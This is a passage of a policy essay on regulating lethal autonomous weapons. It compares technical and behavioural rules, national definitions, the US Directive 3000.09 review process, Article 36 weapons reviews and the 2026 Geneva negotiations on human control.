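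Design duties regulate the weapon's software most closely. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, would prefer that nobody develop lethal autonomous weapons. Failing that, they want makers to obtain type approval, as car makers do, and to submit the software, a specification of what it should do, and a computer-checkable proof that it meets the specification. The weapon would also keep a log signed with a secret cryptographic key, so that investigators could detect later tampering.

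The demand for a proof comes from a theorem by Alan Turing. Suppose a program *H* could always determine correctly whether any program would eventually stop on any input. An engineer could then write a program *K* that takes a program's code and uses *H* to check whether that program stops when given its own code. *K* runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When *K* is given its own code, it does the opposite of what *H* predicts, so *H* is not always correct and no such program can exist.

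Englert and colleagues extend the result to the question of whether a program ever reaches a particular instruction, such as one to fire. They construct a program that simulates another program for *n* steps, where *n* is the length of its input, and reaches the instruction only if the other program has stopped by then. Anyone who could always tell whether some input leads to that instruction could also solve Turing's problem. A regulator therefore cannot have one tool that checks all possible software. But checking a finished proof is routine, so it makes sense to put the burden of finding the proof on the maker.

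For a weapon like B, the main obstacle to proof is the specification rather than the theorem. A proof must show that the software meets a written description, and engineers train networks to recognise tanks because they cannot write such a description. The theorem is less of an obstacle because a typical image-recognition network performs the same fixed number of steps on each image and always stops. The number of possible images is also finite, although a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades allows about 10^24,082 of them. Makers could more plausibly prove that the munition never attacks outside a given area or after thirty minutes. Supporters of behavioural rules already want these limits, and formal proof would be a way to enforce them.

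Explainability is another possible design requirement, but supporters of technical rules disagree about it. The ICRC would ban weapons that people cannot sufficiently explain, whereas Simmons-Edler and colleagues put performance in realistic conditions first, because researchers have no agreed standard for interpreting complex models. Performance is easier to measure, but good test results are least useful when the battlefield does not resemble the tests, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

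### Definitions that demand advanced capabilities

A legal definition of autonomous weapons can also refer to the technology inside them. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, examined twelve official definitions and found that only China's and France's mentioned learning. They consider this a serious gap, because the ability to adapt makes weapons unpredictable and responsibility for their actions harder to assign.

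Their own definition covers an artificial agent that can change its "internal states" to pursue a goal in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention. It "may also" be able to change its "transition rules". Its users deploy it to exert physical force, and it can "identify, select or attack" a target by itself. An internal state is the system's configuration at a given moment, and a transition rule determines which state comes next. Weapon A changes state from searching to attacking when a signal matches. Its matching rule stays the same, whereas a weapon that learned in flight could rewrite that rule.

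Taddeo and Blanchard exclude landmines, which in their view merely react to a trigger, but say that both systems with hand-written rules and systems that learn can qualify as autonomous weapons. The distinction between landmines and autonomous weapons is less clear than it looks, since a munition that dives when it detects a matching signal is also reacting to a trigger.

Britain's former definition of an autonomous system was much stricter. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDP 0-30.2*, a now-withdrawn manual on unmanned aircraft, described an automated system as one that follows predefined rules, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system had to be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose among courses of action. Weapon B fits neither description, because nobody wrote down its rules for recognising tanks and it cannot understand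 its commander's intent. Taddeo and Blanchard warn that systems like this end up in a grey area, or that people mistake them for familiar automation and overlook the problems they raise.

According to the manual, truly autonomous weapons were not expected "for many years, if at all". *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, a brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies, argues that such a definition pushes the debate far into the future and ignores weapons already in use. It reports that the British approach won little support at the November 2017 Geneva meeting. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition, according to UK Defence Journal's *Government cautioned over use of AI in warfare*. Computer Weekly reported that the government saw no need for one because IHL already governs the use of autonomous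 weapons.

China's criteria are stricter still. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes to ban weapons that have all of these characteristics:

- lethality, meaning a sufficient payload and the means to kill;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- no possibility of stopping the weapon once it has started;
- indiscriminate killing, whatever the conditions and targets;
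- evolution, meaning that the weapon learns from its environment and expands its abilities to a degree "exceeding human expectations".

In 2018 China used the same list to define lethal autonomous weapons in general. In its 2022 paper, it used the list to separate "unacceptable" weapons from "acceptable" ones. Acceptable weapons remain under human control, and each country would regulate them through its own measures. China's *Working paper* (2025) mentions other position papers on military AI but neither repeats nor withdraws the list.

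A weapon is banned only if it meets every condition, so each condition makes the ban narrower. A weapon with a stop button or a non-lethal payload would fall outside the ban. The exclusion of non-lethal payloads led Canada to question the emphasis on lethality, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, from Reaching Critical Will, a newsletter that follows the Geneva talks. IHL already forbids weapons that kill regardless of target, so the ban would add little to existing law. A maker could also write down expectations broad enough to claim that its weapon never exceeded them.

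These definitions have the opposite effect to a trigger based on machine learning. Simmons-Edler and colleagues set a low threshold to cover weapons that armies already use, and criticise definitions that require "full autonomy" or "superhuman learning" because they exclude most of those weapons.

### Two objections and some answers

Lundgren and Wood call such definitions "demanding". They think a basic definition should neither depend on whether the weapons exist yet nor decide in advance whether they are lawful.

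The point about existence is a strong objection to the British and Chinese definitions, because a government could support a ban based on either one and still develop every weapon it has planned. China defends its definition by arguing that some steps in an attack can be autonomous without making the attack indiscriminate, so a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their peaceful use of the technology. It cites the protocol on blinding lasers as a model for a narrow ban. Chinese delegates have also denied that their definition is narrow. In interviews quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, they said that rapid progress could soon lead to weapons with no human oversight.

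A ban on future weapons can be worth having, since governments most easily give up weapons they have not yet bought. But this does not justify using the ban's criteria to define the whole subject. China's two categories partly address this problem, because weapons outside the ban would still face some regulation. However, each state would choose its own measures for those weapons, so the only rules common to all states would be the ban, which would cover almost no weapons.

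The other objection is that some definitions make autonomous weapons illegal from the start. Lundgren and Wood raise it against Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, arguing that no state could lawfully deploy a weapon that changes its own internal states and perhaps its own programming. If every autonomous weapon did this by definition, only a complete ban would be left to discuss.

This seems to misrepresent the definition. The ability to change transition rules is optional, and a weapon can change its internal state without learning, as Weapon A does whenever it stops searching and starts to dive. If changing an internal state were illegal, a great many guided weapons would be illegal too.

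Taddeo and Blanchard did invite the misreading, however. They give a neural network's weights as an example of its internal state, and weights normally change only when the network learns. Elsewhere they say their definition refers to an agent "endowed with some abilities for changing its transition rules", without the "may". Lundgren and Wood also note that Taddeo and Blanchard later used the definition in criticisms of autonomous weapons, and that these criticisms assume continuous learning.

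Another complaint is that the definition depends on the purpose of deployment. An armed drone sent out only to take photographs would not count as an autonomous weapon on that flight, but would become one if its operators changed the mission halfway. This problem is easier to fix, by replacing "deployed" with "designed" in the definition.

The dispute is partly about what a definition is for. Researchers comparing many kinds of weapon need a neutral term, while drafters of a ban want to describe exactly what they consider unacceptable. Lundgren and Wood's modular scheme allows for both, since drafters of a specific ban could add learning during use to the basic definition. *On the Definition of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Koniar, 2024) is more pessimistic, arguing that neither definitions based on human control nor those based on a machine's capabilities can yet serve as a basis for regulation.

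### Could a maker change the method and keep the conduct?

The technical rules and definitions give very different results for the four example weapons.

| Weapon | Machine learning as trigger | Ban on learning after deployment | Taddeo and Blanchard's definition | Former UK definition | China's five characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: radar-hunting munition, hand-written rules | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
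| B: vehicle-hunting munition, frozen network | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| C: same network, operator confirms | Covered | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| D: remotely piloted drone | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Weapon C probably falls under Taddeo and Blanchard's definition because they require a weapon only to "identify, select or attack", not to do all three, and they allow for a human in the loop. Their definition is supposedly demanding, but on this point it is broader than the ICRC's.

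The simplest way to avoid a technical rule is to relabel the product. The UK Ministry of Defence observed that manufacturers "can use any terminology they wish" and often call a product autonomous when the British military would consider it automated. At present the "autonomous" label helps to sell drones, but if it brought extra tests and delays, manufacturers would quickly switch to "automated". Definitions based on understanding or intent are the easiest to evade this way, because no agreed test shows whether a machine understands anything. Whether developers fitted a model to data is a clearer factual question, although an outsider would need their records or code to answer it.

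A manufacturer could also replace the method, and how well this works depends on how the rule describes it. A rule that mentions only neural networks is weak. Many common networks divide all possible images into a finite number of regions, and within region *i* the score, before any final rescaling, is a simple weighted sum:

*w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ

In principle, an engineer could write out such a network as a list of if-then rules, one for each region, that gives the same score for every image. The list would be impractically long for a network of useful size, so a maker would more likely train a different kind of model on the same images. A rule on machine learning in general would cover both replacements, because their numbers still come from data.

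Simmons-Edler and colleagues use this broader wording but add that machine learning must be "necessary for system function". The maker of weapon B could install a crude hand-written program that attacks any large, warm object, and argue that the munition works without its network. The munition would work badly that way, and no sensible army would use it so, but the legal dispute might last for years. A safer test would be whether machine learning contributes to the choice of target in normal use.

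A ban on learning after deployment is easier to get around. The maker could freeze the network during each flight, collect the day's images, retrain it overnight and load the new version in the morning. No munition would learn in the air, but by the end of the week the army would be using a different weapon from the one it tested. A limit on updates without new tests would close this gap if it defined which updates count.

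Some systems can also adapt without changing their parameters. Suppose that weapon B's score depended on a memory *s* of what it had seen since launch, as well as on the image *x* and the fixed parameters *θ*:

*f*(*x*, *s*, *θ*)

After seeing several tanks under camouflage nets, the munition might begin to treat any net as a sign of a tank, even though its parameters *θ* had not changed. A ban that referred to parameters would not cover this. Article 36's proposed ban on weapons that can change the conditions under which they apply force would cover it, so the behavioural wording is better for this danger.

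A rule triggered by machine learning would not cover Weapon A, so there would be no need to evade it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues are content to leave the early Harpy to existing rules because its tracking is simple and predictable. That addresses the concern about strange errors, but not the danger to a hospital when the weapon attacks a radar parked beside it.

The trigger may also become less useful as machine learning spreads. If nearly every new weapon contains a learned component that affects targeting, a rule meant to single out unusual risks will apply to nearly everything, and regulators will need another way to decide which weapons deserve the most attention. A standing forum could adjust the criteria more easily than treaty members could amend a treaty.

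For now, the trigger for the extra tests still separates C from D, and a manufacturer cannot avoid it by adding a confirm button. It would also cover changes that are invisible from outside. If a software update began drawing boxes around likely targets on the screen of D's pilot, the drone, missile and pilot would not change, but the extra tests would apply because a network would now be helping to select targets.

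## The case for relying on existing law, testing and weapons reviews

The United States, Russia and Türkiye doubt that states need either kind of new rule. They argue that IHL already governs every weapon, whatever software it runs. If a commander sends weapon B down a road full of buses, the attack may well be illegal today, and a treaty on neural networks or confirm buttons would not change that. On this view, governments should apply existing law by testing weapons and having lawyers review them before soldiers use them.

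Supporters of a treaty also accept that IHL applies, but they say it is not specific enough. The third view therefore depends on whether national procedures turn general duties into specific limits. The United States has published its main procedure, so its version of this view is the easiest to judge.

### American, Russian and Turkish reasons

The United States argues, in part, that autonomy can protect civilians. In a 2018 white paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US government argued that automated targeting can let weapons "strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". If tests confirm this for a weapon like B, that is a good reason not to ban autonomous weapons or neural networks outright, but a weaker reason to reject the ICRC's limits, which could still allow B to hunt tanks in unpopulated areas.

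Washington also thinks a treaty is premature. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva experts, the United States said that work on how IHL applies was critical to carrying out principles the group had already agreed. Another American statement that month, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), added that "form must follow function", presumably meaning that states should settle what they want to achieve before choosing a treaty or something looser. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate, because states still seemed to disagree about basic matters. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Geneva talks, countered in a Reuters interview carried by Al-Monitor (2026) that technology will overtake states if they wait.

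According to Breaking Defense, the United States also fears that a treaty would hold back useful technology in the countries that obeyed it, and would not cover faulty algorithms outside autonomous weapons. The second worry is partly valid, because a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover weapon C. The American alternative is a non-binding declaration on all military uses of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

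Russia puts more weight on defence. Jurist reports that at the November 2026 conference Russia argued that existing IHL already governs autonomous technologies, raised procedural objections, and cited its own earlier working paper. In that paper, Russia had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and must proceed by consensus. The appeal to defence interests goes further than the claim that existing law is sufficient, because a state could accept that a new rule would save civilians and still reject it on the grounds that it would weaken its defence too much.

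Türkiye set out the most precise legal position in September 2026, shortly before the experts adopted their report. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, its delegate was ready to accept the text on the understanding that it created no new obligations. The delegate said that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye reads "must" in the text as a reminder of duties that each state already has. It is not party to Additional Protocol I, and it said that accepting the text did not mean recognising these duties as customary law, which would bind states whatever treaties they had signed.

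The remark about constant control opposes a demand that few treaty supporters make. The ICRC, for example, would let many weapons attack on their own within limits. The rest of the statement matters more, because it shows how a government can agree to a text about human control without agreeing to do anything differently.

### Which version of the US directive applies

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department first issued it in 2012, and the latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023.

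Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote in March that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently" removed the 2023 directive's requirement for human judgment. Later that month, the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, still described the directive and this requirement as current policy. In June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year.

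The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since, so the 2023 text is the best available guide, although an unpublished revision may have replaced it. The law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days.

### From classification to senior approval

Under the directive, the department must first decide whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a munition that searches for any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

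Under the directive, a weapon's classification depends as much on how its operators intend to use it as on its hardware. The directive classes some homing missiles as semi-autonomous even though they find their target after launch, because crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view. If an army fired weapon B only at formations its operators had already picked out, it could plausibly call B semi-autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions should be updated because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

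Both classes must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service says the appropriate level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare, and even between functions of one weapon. Judgment here means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it, so a commander who sends weapon A over a chosen area for a chosen time may satisfy the standard. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update at the Pentagon, called it a myth in War on the Rocks that the directive bans any autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop.

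The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or request operator input. This requirement resembles the ICRC's limit on scale, except that the commander chooses the limit and the directive sets no maximum.

Before fielding a weapon of either class, the department must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, testers must also check that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it using new data. Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. The United States therefore has several technical rules in its own policy, although it opposes a treaty that would impose them.

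The directive calls for the department to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the fewest possible. It assigns one of the under secretaries to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

Autonomous weapons normally also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding they look at test results, operators' training and the final legal review, and check that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, its data or its use. The directive exempts four groups from this senior review:

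- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by attacking incoming objects;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels by attacking objects;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

An autonomous weapon that attacks people with lethal force therefore needs senior review, while a ship's missile interceptor does not. But the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", which is when commanders are most likely to want an untried weapon.

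| Weapon | Class under the directive | Senior review | Testing under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: radar-hunting munition, hand-written rules | Autonomous | Needed | Needed |
| B: vehicle-hunting munition, frozen network | Autonomous, unless fired only at groups an operator has selected | Needed if autonomous | Needed |
| C: same network, operator confirms | Semi-autonomous | Not needed | Needed |
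| D: remotely piloted drone | Semi-autonomous if its missile homes by itself | Not needed | Needed if its missile homes by itself |

The directive covers more than either simple kind of new rule. It requires the Pentagon to test both A and C, whereas a rule on autonomous function misses C and a rule on machine learning misses A. The directive does not cover mines, which many treaty supporters count as autonomous weapons.

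### After a software change

Critics often say, roughly correctly, that the directive does not specify how large a model update must be to require new testing, but this criticism conflates two different requirements.

The first requirement is that "any further changes" made after a weapon's initial operational tests must undergo "appropriate" testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. Even a small update to weapon B's network should therefore get some tests. But "appropriate" could mean an afternoon of simulation or a month of trials in several landscapes.

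The other requirement, a new senior review, does have a threshold. It applies if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, so that the weapon falls outside their approval. The directive gives no measure of a substantial difference. Suppose engineers retrain B's network on 5,000 new images so that it recognises tanks under camouflage nets. The mission and intended targets stay the same, but the network may now also react to nets over market stalls. Whether this needs a new review depends on what the original approval covered and on who interprets it.

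The directive also requires extra tests, as the Pentagon's testing director decides, for each new or revised "operating state", which it defines as a variable or vector reflecting the system's status. This suits software with a short list of states, such as searching, tracking and diving, but a retrained network could keep all three and still attack different targets. The Congressional Research Service reads the rule more broadly, giving machine learning as an example of something that can change an operating state. That reading is better for safety, but an explicit rule on retrained models would be better than relying on interpretation.

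### What lawyers ask in a weapons review

The legal review inside this process is a version of the one required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon, as a CCW protocol bans blinding lasers. They also ask whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. They can reject the weapon, approve it, or approve it with restrictions, such as allowing its use only at sea.

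The duty binds Russia, which is party to the protocol. The United States and Türkiye are not parties, but American policy still requires legal reviews, including for modified weapons. Türkiye said in September that each state should conduct the reviews described in the Geneva text according to its own obligations, which leaves unclear what Türkiye thinks it is required to do.

Campaigners worry that the text could make reviews look optional. An earlier draft introduced its measures for preventing harm, including reviews, with the words "in addition to their legal obligations". In a January statement, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked negotiators to delete the phrase because reviews are already a legal duty for many states. Stop Killer Robots made the same request in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session.

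A trained model is harder to review because it has no matching rule for the reviewer to read. A lawyer reviewing weapon B has to ask engineers what the network attacks by mistake, how often, and in which landscapes. The answers are only as good as the tests, and it is difficult to establish whether tests can reveal such failures. A sensible approval would name a version of the network and the conditions in which the army may use it, for example against armoured vehicles in open country. The protocol requires a review of a "new" weapon but does not say when a retrained weapon counts as new.

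Reviews also have limits that testing cannot remove. A review covers a weapon and its expected uses, but a commander has to judge each actual attack. Reviewers also have to apply the law as it stands. If it is wrong for a machine to select people as targets, but no law forbids it, a conscientious reviewer still has to approve a weapon that does so accurately. Reviews are therefore not a sufficient response to people who want the law itself to change.

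### Secrecy and uneven standards

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well these procedures work. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the directive's review process for any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a spokesperson's statement from 2019, seven years after the directive began, that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review, the directive's strictest procedure. Perhaps no weapon qualified, or officials interpreted the exemptions broadly.

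Some of this secrecy has good military reasons. If an army published weapon B's error rates and training images, its enemy would learn how to disguise its tanks. Türkiye likewise insisted that nobody should read the Geneva report as requiring states to share source code or training data. But an enemy would learn very little from how many weapons officials have reviewed and how many they rejected. Congress has gone some way towards more openness by requiring the Pentagon to report to it every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to notify it of any waiver. These reports may help American legislators, but they do not give a foreign government the right to check anything.

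Standards also differ between allies. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional reading, compares the American phrase with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The phrases sound alike, but an American and a British officer in the same headquarters could apply them differently to the same munition. Defenders of national rules can answer that submarines and city patrols need different controls. That supports varying the rules by weapon, as Amoroso and Tamburrini also propose, but it doesn't justify different national rules for the same weapon.

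### Speed and the consent of powerful states

A government can also rewrite its own policy, whereas rules in a statute would be harder for one administration to undo. The June memorandum aims at "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", though it also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that people can monitor and correct. In a letter, US senator Gallego (2026) questions whether 90 days is enough time to analyse the dangers of a new directive, including friendly fire. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the defence secretary had already ordered suppliers in January to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The AI company Anthropic then refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it. Gaps in the law matter a great deal if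 legality is the only limit on how the military uses these models.

Supporters of national policy see easy revision as a strength. The Pentagon can now revisit its directive every year, whereas states have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. It also says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest, so the race may be less advanced than the argument for speed implies.

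CSIS would nevertheless extend the directive's definition to software that selects targets and commands other weapons without further human intervention, and it wants careful evaluation built into such systems. Its proposal shows that a government can quickly widen a behavioural rule whose text it controls.

The best argument for the third view may be political. A strict treaty would not bind the United States or Russia if they stayed out, and in November 2026 their opposition was enough to prevent a mandate to negotiate one. A modest standard they followed could protect more civilians than a strict one they ignored, but only if it changed what powerful states do. Türkiye was willing to accept the Geneva text because it reads the text as adding nothing to its obligations. Directive 3000.09 is a better example of a standard that changes practice, since it obliges the Pentagon to test a weapon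 like C and re-examine it after every software change, requirements that IHL does not spell out.

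## What states agreed in Geneva in 2026

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report containing a set of elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed to it. The report is not binding, but the group works by consensus, so the United States, Russia and China had to accept the same text as Austria and Brazil, which want a treaty. Most of the clauses they agreed on are behavioural.

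The Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, built the report from a draft that he kept revising. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists versions from December 2025 and June, July and early September 2026 before the final one. Paragraph numbers and some of the substance differ between versions.

### The December draft, clause by clause

The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) by function, much as the ICRC does, describing it as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components. The definition does not mention AI, and it still applies if an operator has set the target parameters beforehand. It therefore covers weapons A and B but not C.

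Several bans follow, most of which restate IHL for this kind of weapon. The most demanding one forbids using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Weapon B might meet this requirement over an empty desert and fail it on the same day over a road to a market.

The draft then calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to achieve it. States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself. They should also restrict it to a defined perimeter and to military objects. These measures resemble what the ICRC and Article 36 ask for, but the draft gives no figures for any of them.

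Only one measure names an AI method. It requires that a weapon be unable to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This measure is more behavioural than it looks, because it restricts changes to the mission and lists machine learning as just one way of causing them. It would apply if a hand-written program let a munition extend its own search area, but not if a learning system only adjusted the munition's steering for a crosswind.

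The clause might also fail to cover the danger that most worries critics of learning weapons. Suppose weapon B could retrain itself in flight and began to treat tractors with raised ploughs as tanks. Its orders would still specify tanks, the same area and the same hour, so its owner could argue that no mission parameter had changed.

Other clauses are procedural and cover what states should do before or after using a weapon, such as testing it or investigating an incident. The table groups the main clauses by type and shows what happened to them in the 2026 talks.

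| Clause in the December draft | Kind | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition by function | Behavioural | Reworded |
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Behavioural | Kept |
| No making or transferring of weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Behavioural | Deleted |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Behavioural | Became "control and human judgment" |
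| Limits on types of targets, duration and area | Behavioural | Kept |
| Limit on number of engagements | Behavioural | Chair proposed deletion |
| Defined perimeter, military objects only | Behavioural | Deleted |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Behavioural, with a technical example | Kept and reworded |
| Legal reviews, including of modified weapons | Procedural | Reviews kept, threshold for modifications disputed |
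| Realistic testing, training of operators | Procedural | Details disputed |
| Measures against bias, including in data sets | Procedural, partly technical | Safeguards on bias kept |
| Accountability and investigation of incidents | Procedural | Accountability kept, some wording loosened |

The July draft added a requirement that is closer to a technical rule than anything in the December version. The ICRC describes it as requiring "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" in how the weapon operates and functions. The requirement does not specify a method, but a weapon controlled by a short hand-written rule would meet it far more easily than one controlled by a large neural network.

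### From "human control" to "control"

The United Nations (2026) speech-recognition transcript of 1 September shows that treaty supporters had already made concessions on human control. Sweden recalled years of broad support for "meaningful human control" and said that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was already a compromise. The United States disliked "context-appropriate" unless the text explained it. By then the Chair's wording no longer included the adjective, and a separate paragraph listed factors to consider, such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. Cuba asked for the adjective to be restored.

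The Chair also proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment", and many delegations spoke about the change. If "human" no longer describes "control", limits built into the machine may count as control. The United States welcomed the change for roughly this reason, saying that weapons have contained automated controls for decades and that these carry out human judgments. Egypt feared that a weapon could then be considered acceptable because of its technical controls alone, with human judgment treated as secondary.

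The US position has merit because software that keeps a munition inside a boundary is a form of control, and most proposed limits on area and duration would rely on such software. But the software cannot determine whether an attack inside the boundary is still lawful. A person has to judge that, and the longer the munition flies, the more likely that judgment is to be out of date.

Ireland proposed wording to prevent one decision before launch from standing in for human judgment indefinitely. It allowed people to exercise control indirectly, but required them to keep both the judgment that IHL demands and the capacity to act on it "throughout the operation of the system". Germany liked most of the proposal but suggested cutting that phrase, because it might imply constant oversight, which IHL does not require. For a radar-hunting munition that circles for nine hours, Ireland's version would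 seem to require a way to call it off in the eighth hour, whereas a careful decision at launch might satisfy Germany's.

Delegates also disagreed about whether the listed measures were duties. The Chair had deliberately avoided verbs such as "must" and "should" in this part of the text. South Korea and the Czech Republic read the measures as examples from which states could choose. Ireland answered that if the measures became optional, the text would only restate IHL. Egypt complained that the paragraph had no grammatical subject, so no state was clearly responsible for carrying out the measures.

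The Chair also proposed deleting the limit on the number of engagements, because he thought "scale of the operation" already covered it. Egypt called the limit one of the few safeguards in the text that anyone could quantify and verify. The Czech delegate replied that a weapon facing many incoming threats may have to fire many times within moments. That is a good argument for setting a high limit for missile defences, but it hardly justifies having no limit for drones used to hunt lorries.

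According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair told a preparatory meeting that the adopted report includes a requirement of control and human judgment, meant to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. The reference to armed conflict follows an American proposal. The United States had objected to the broader phrase "international law" because it might suggest that the idea of human control has a legal basis outside the rules on attacks. Portugal and Chile had preferred the broader phrase.

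### Learning, modified weapons and data

Some form of the clause on mission parameters remained after the September negotiations. By then delegates were also discussing target parameters. Including these would help with a weapon that learns to attack tractors. Delegates were also discussing a requirement that a human carry out or authorise each important change.

Türkiye wanted this requirement to apply only while the weapon was "active in an operational context". The Chair had removed those words, and Germany agreed with him that a weapon should never rewrite its own parameters. Türkiye argued that weapons need some freedom when an enemy jams their communications, and suggested as an alternative that a human could authorise the later use of a weapon that had already modified itself. A munition could then learn on its own between missions as long as an officer approved the next launch, but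 that approval would mean little without new tests.

The threshold for a change also differed between drafts. The December draft used "significantly" and a later version used "substantially". New Zealand proposed "materially" because a small change can have a large effect. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 3 September, the Chair then used "material" throughout his revised draft. Of the three words, it suits neural networks best, since a slight adjustment to the numbers inside a network can change which vehicles it attacks. The states that own the weapons would still decide what is material.

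It is less clear whether the clause still names machine learning. Italy said on 1 September that the clause restrained AI systems that "self-learn after activation". On the last day, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood paragraph 36(d) to leave room for autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, such as navigation and self-protection. Neither statement settles the question. The answer may matter little legally, because the December wording gave machine learning only as an example. Without the example, the clause would still apply to a weapon that widened its search area through learning.

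A separate clause covers changes that engineers make. In December it called for a review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. If an army retrained weapon B every night, this clause would matter more than the one on mission parameters, because people would be making the changes. On 2 September, Mexico shared Belgium's concern about limiting reviews to "substantial" changes (United Nations, *6th Meeting*, transcript, 2026).

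Mexico also linked algorithmic bias to testing and said that trials should reflect how unpredictable real combat is. The December draft asked states to reduce unintended bias "as much as possible", including bias in data sets. If B's training images came almost entirely from Europe, for example, its makers would have to address that. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on bias that were still in the draft of 3 September, the day before adoption.

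The Chair kept the paragraph on predictability and explainability in that draft too, but added an explanation because some delegations said the terms had no agreed meaning in IHL. He also weakened a related duty, so that states would have to ensure that a weapon can be understood rather than that people do understand it. A state might therefore comply even if a commander never read the test report.

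### A definition that may cover a whole network

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes weapons and technological components "operating together". Together, they must be "capable of" carrying out the whole attack, from identifying a target to engaging it, without an operator stepping in and "in a way that results in loss of life". The legal scholar Aurel Sari calls the wording a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

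Sari's first concern is the loss of the words "functionally integrated". They suggested that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. He gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon under the earlier drafts. But the two operate together. The Chair told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this.

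Modern armies increasingly link sensors, software and weapons that no one designed as a single machine. For example, a drone might film a road before software in a command vehicle picks out a lorry, a second drone confirms the match, and the nearest munition attacks. An hour later, different machines could do each of these jobs. Sari concludes that the combination that counts as the weapon is not fixed, and that lawyers cannot always identify it in advance.

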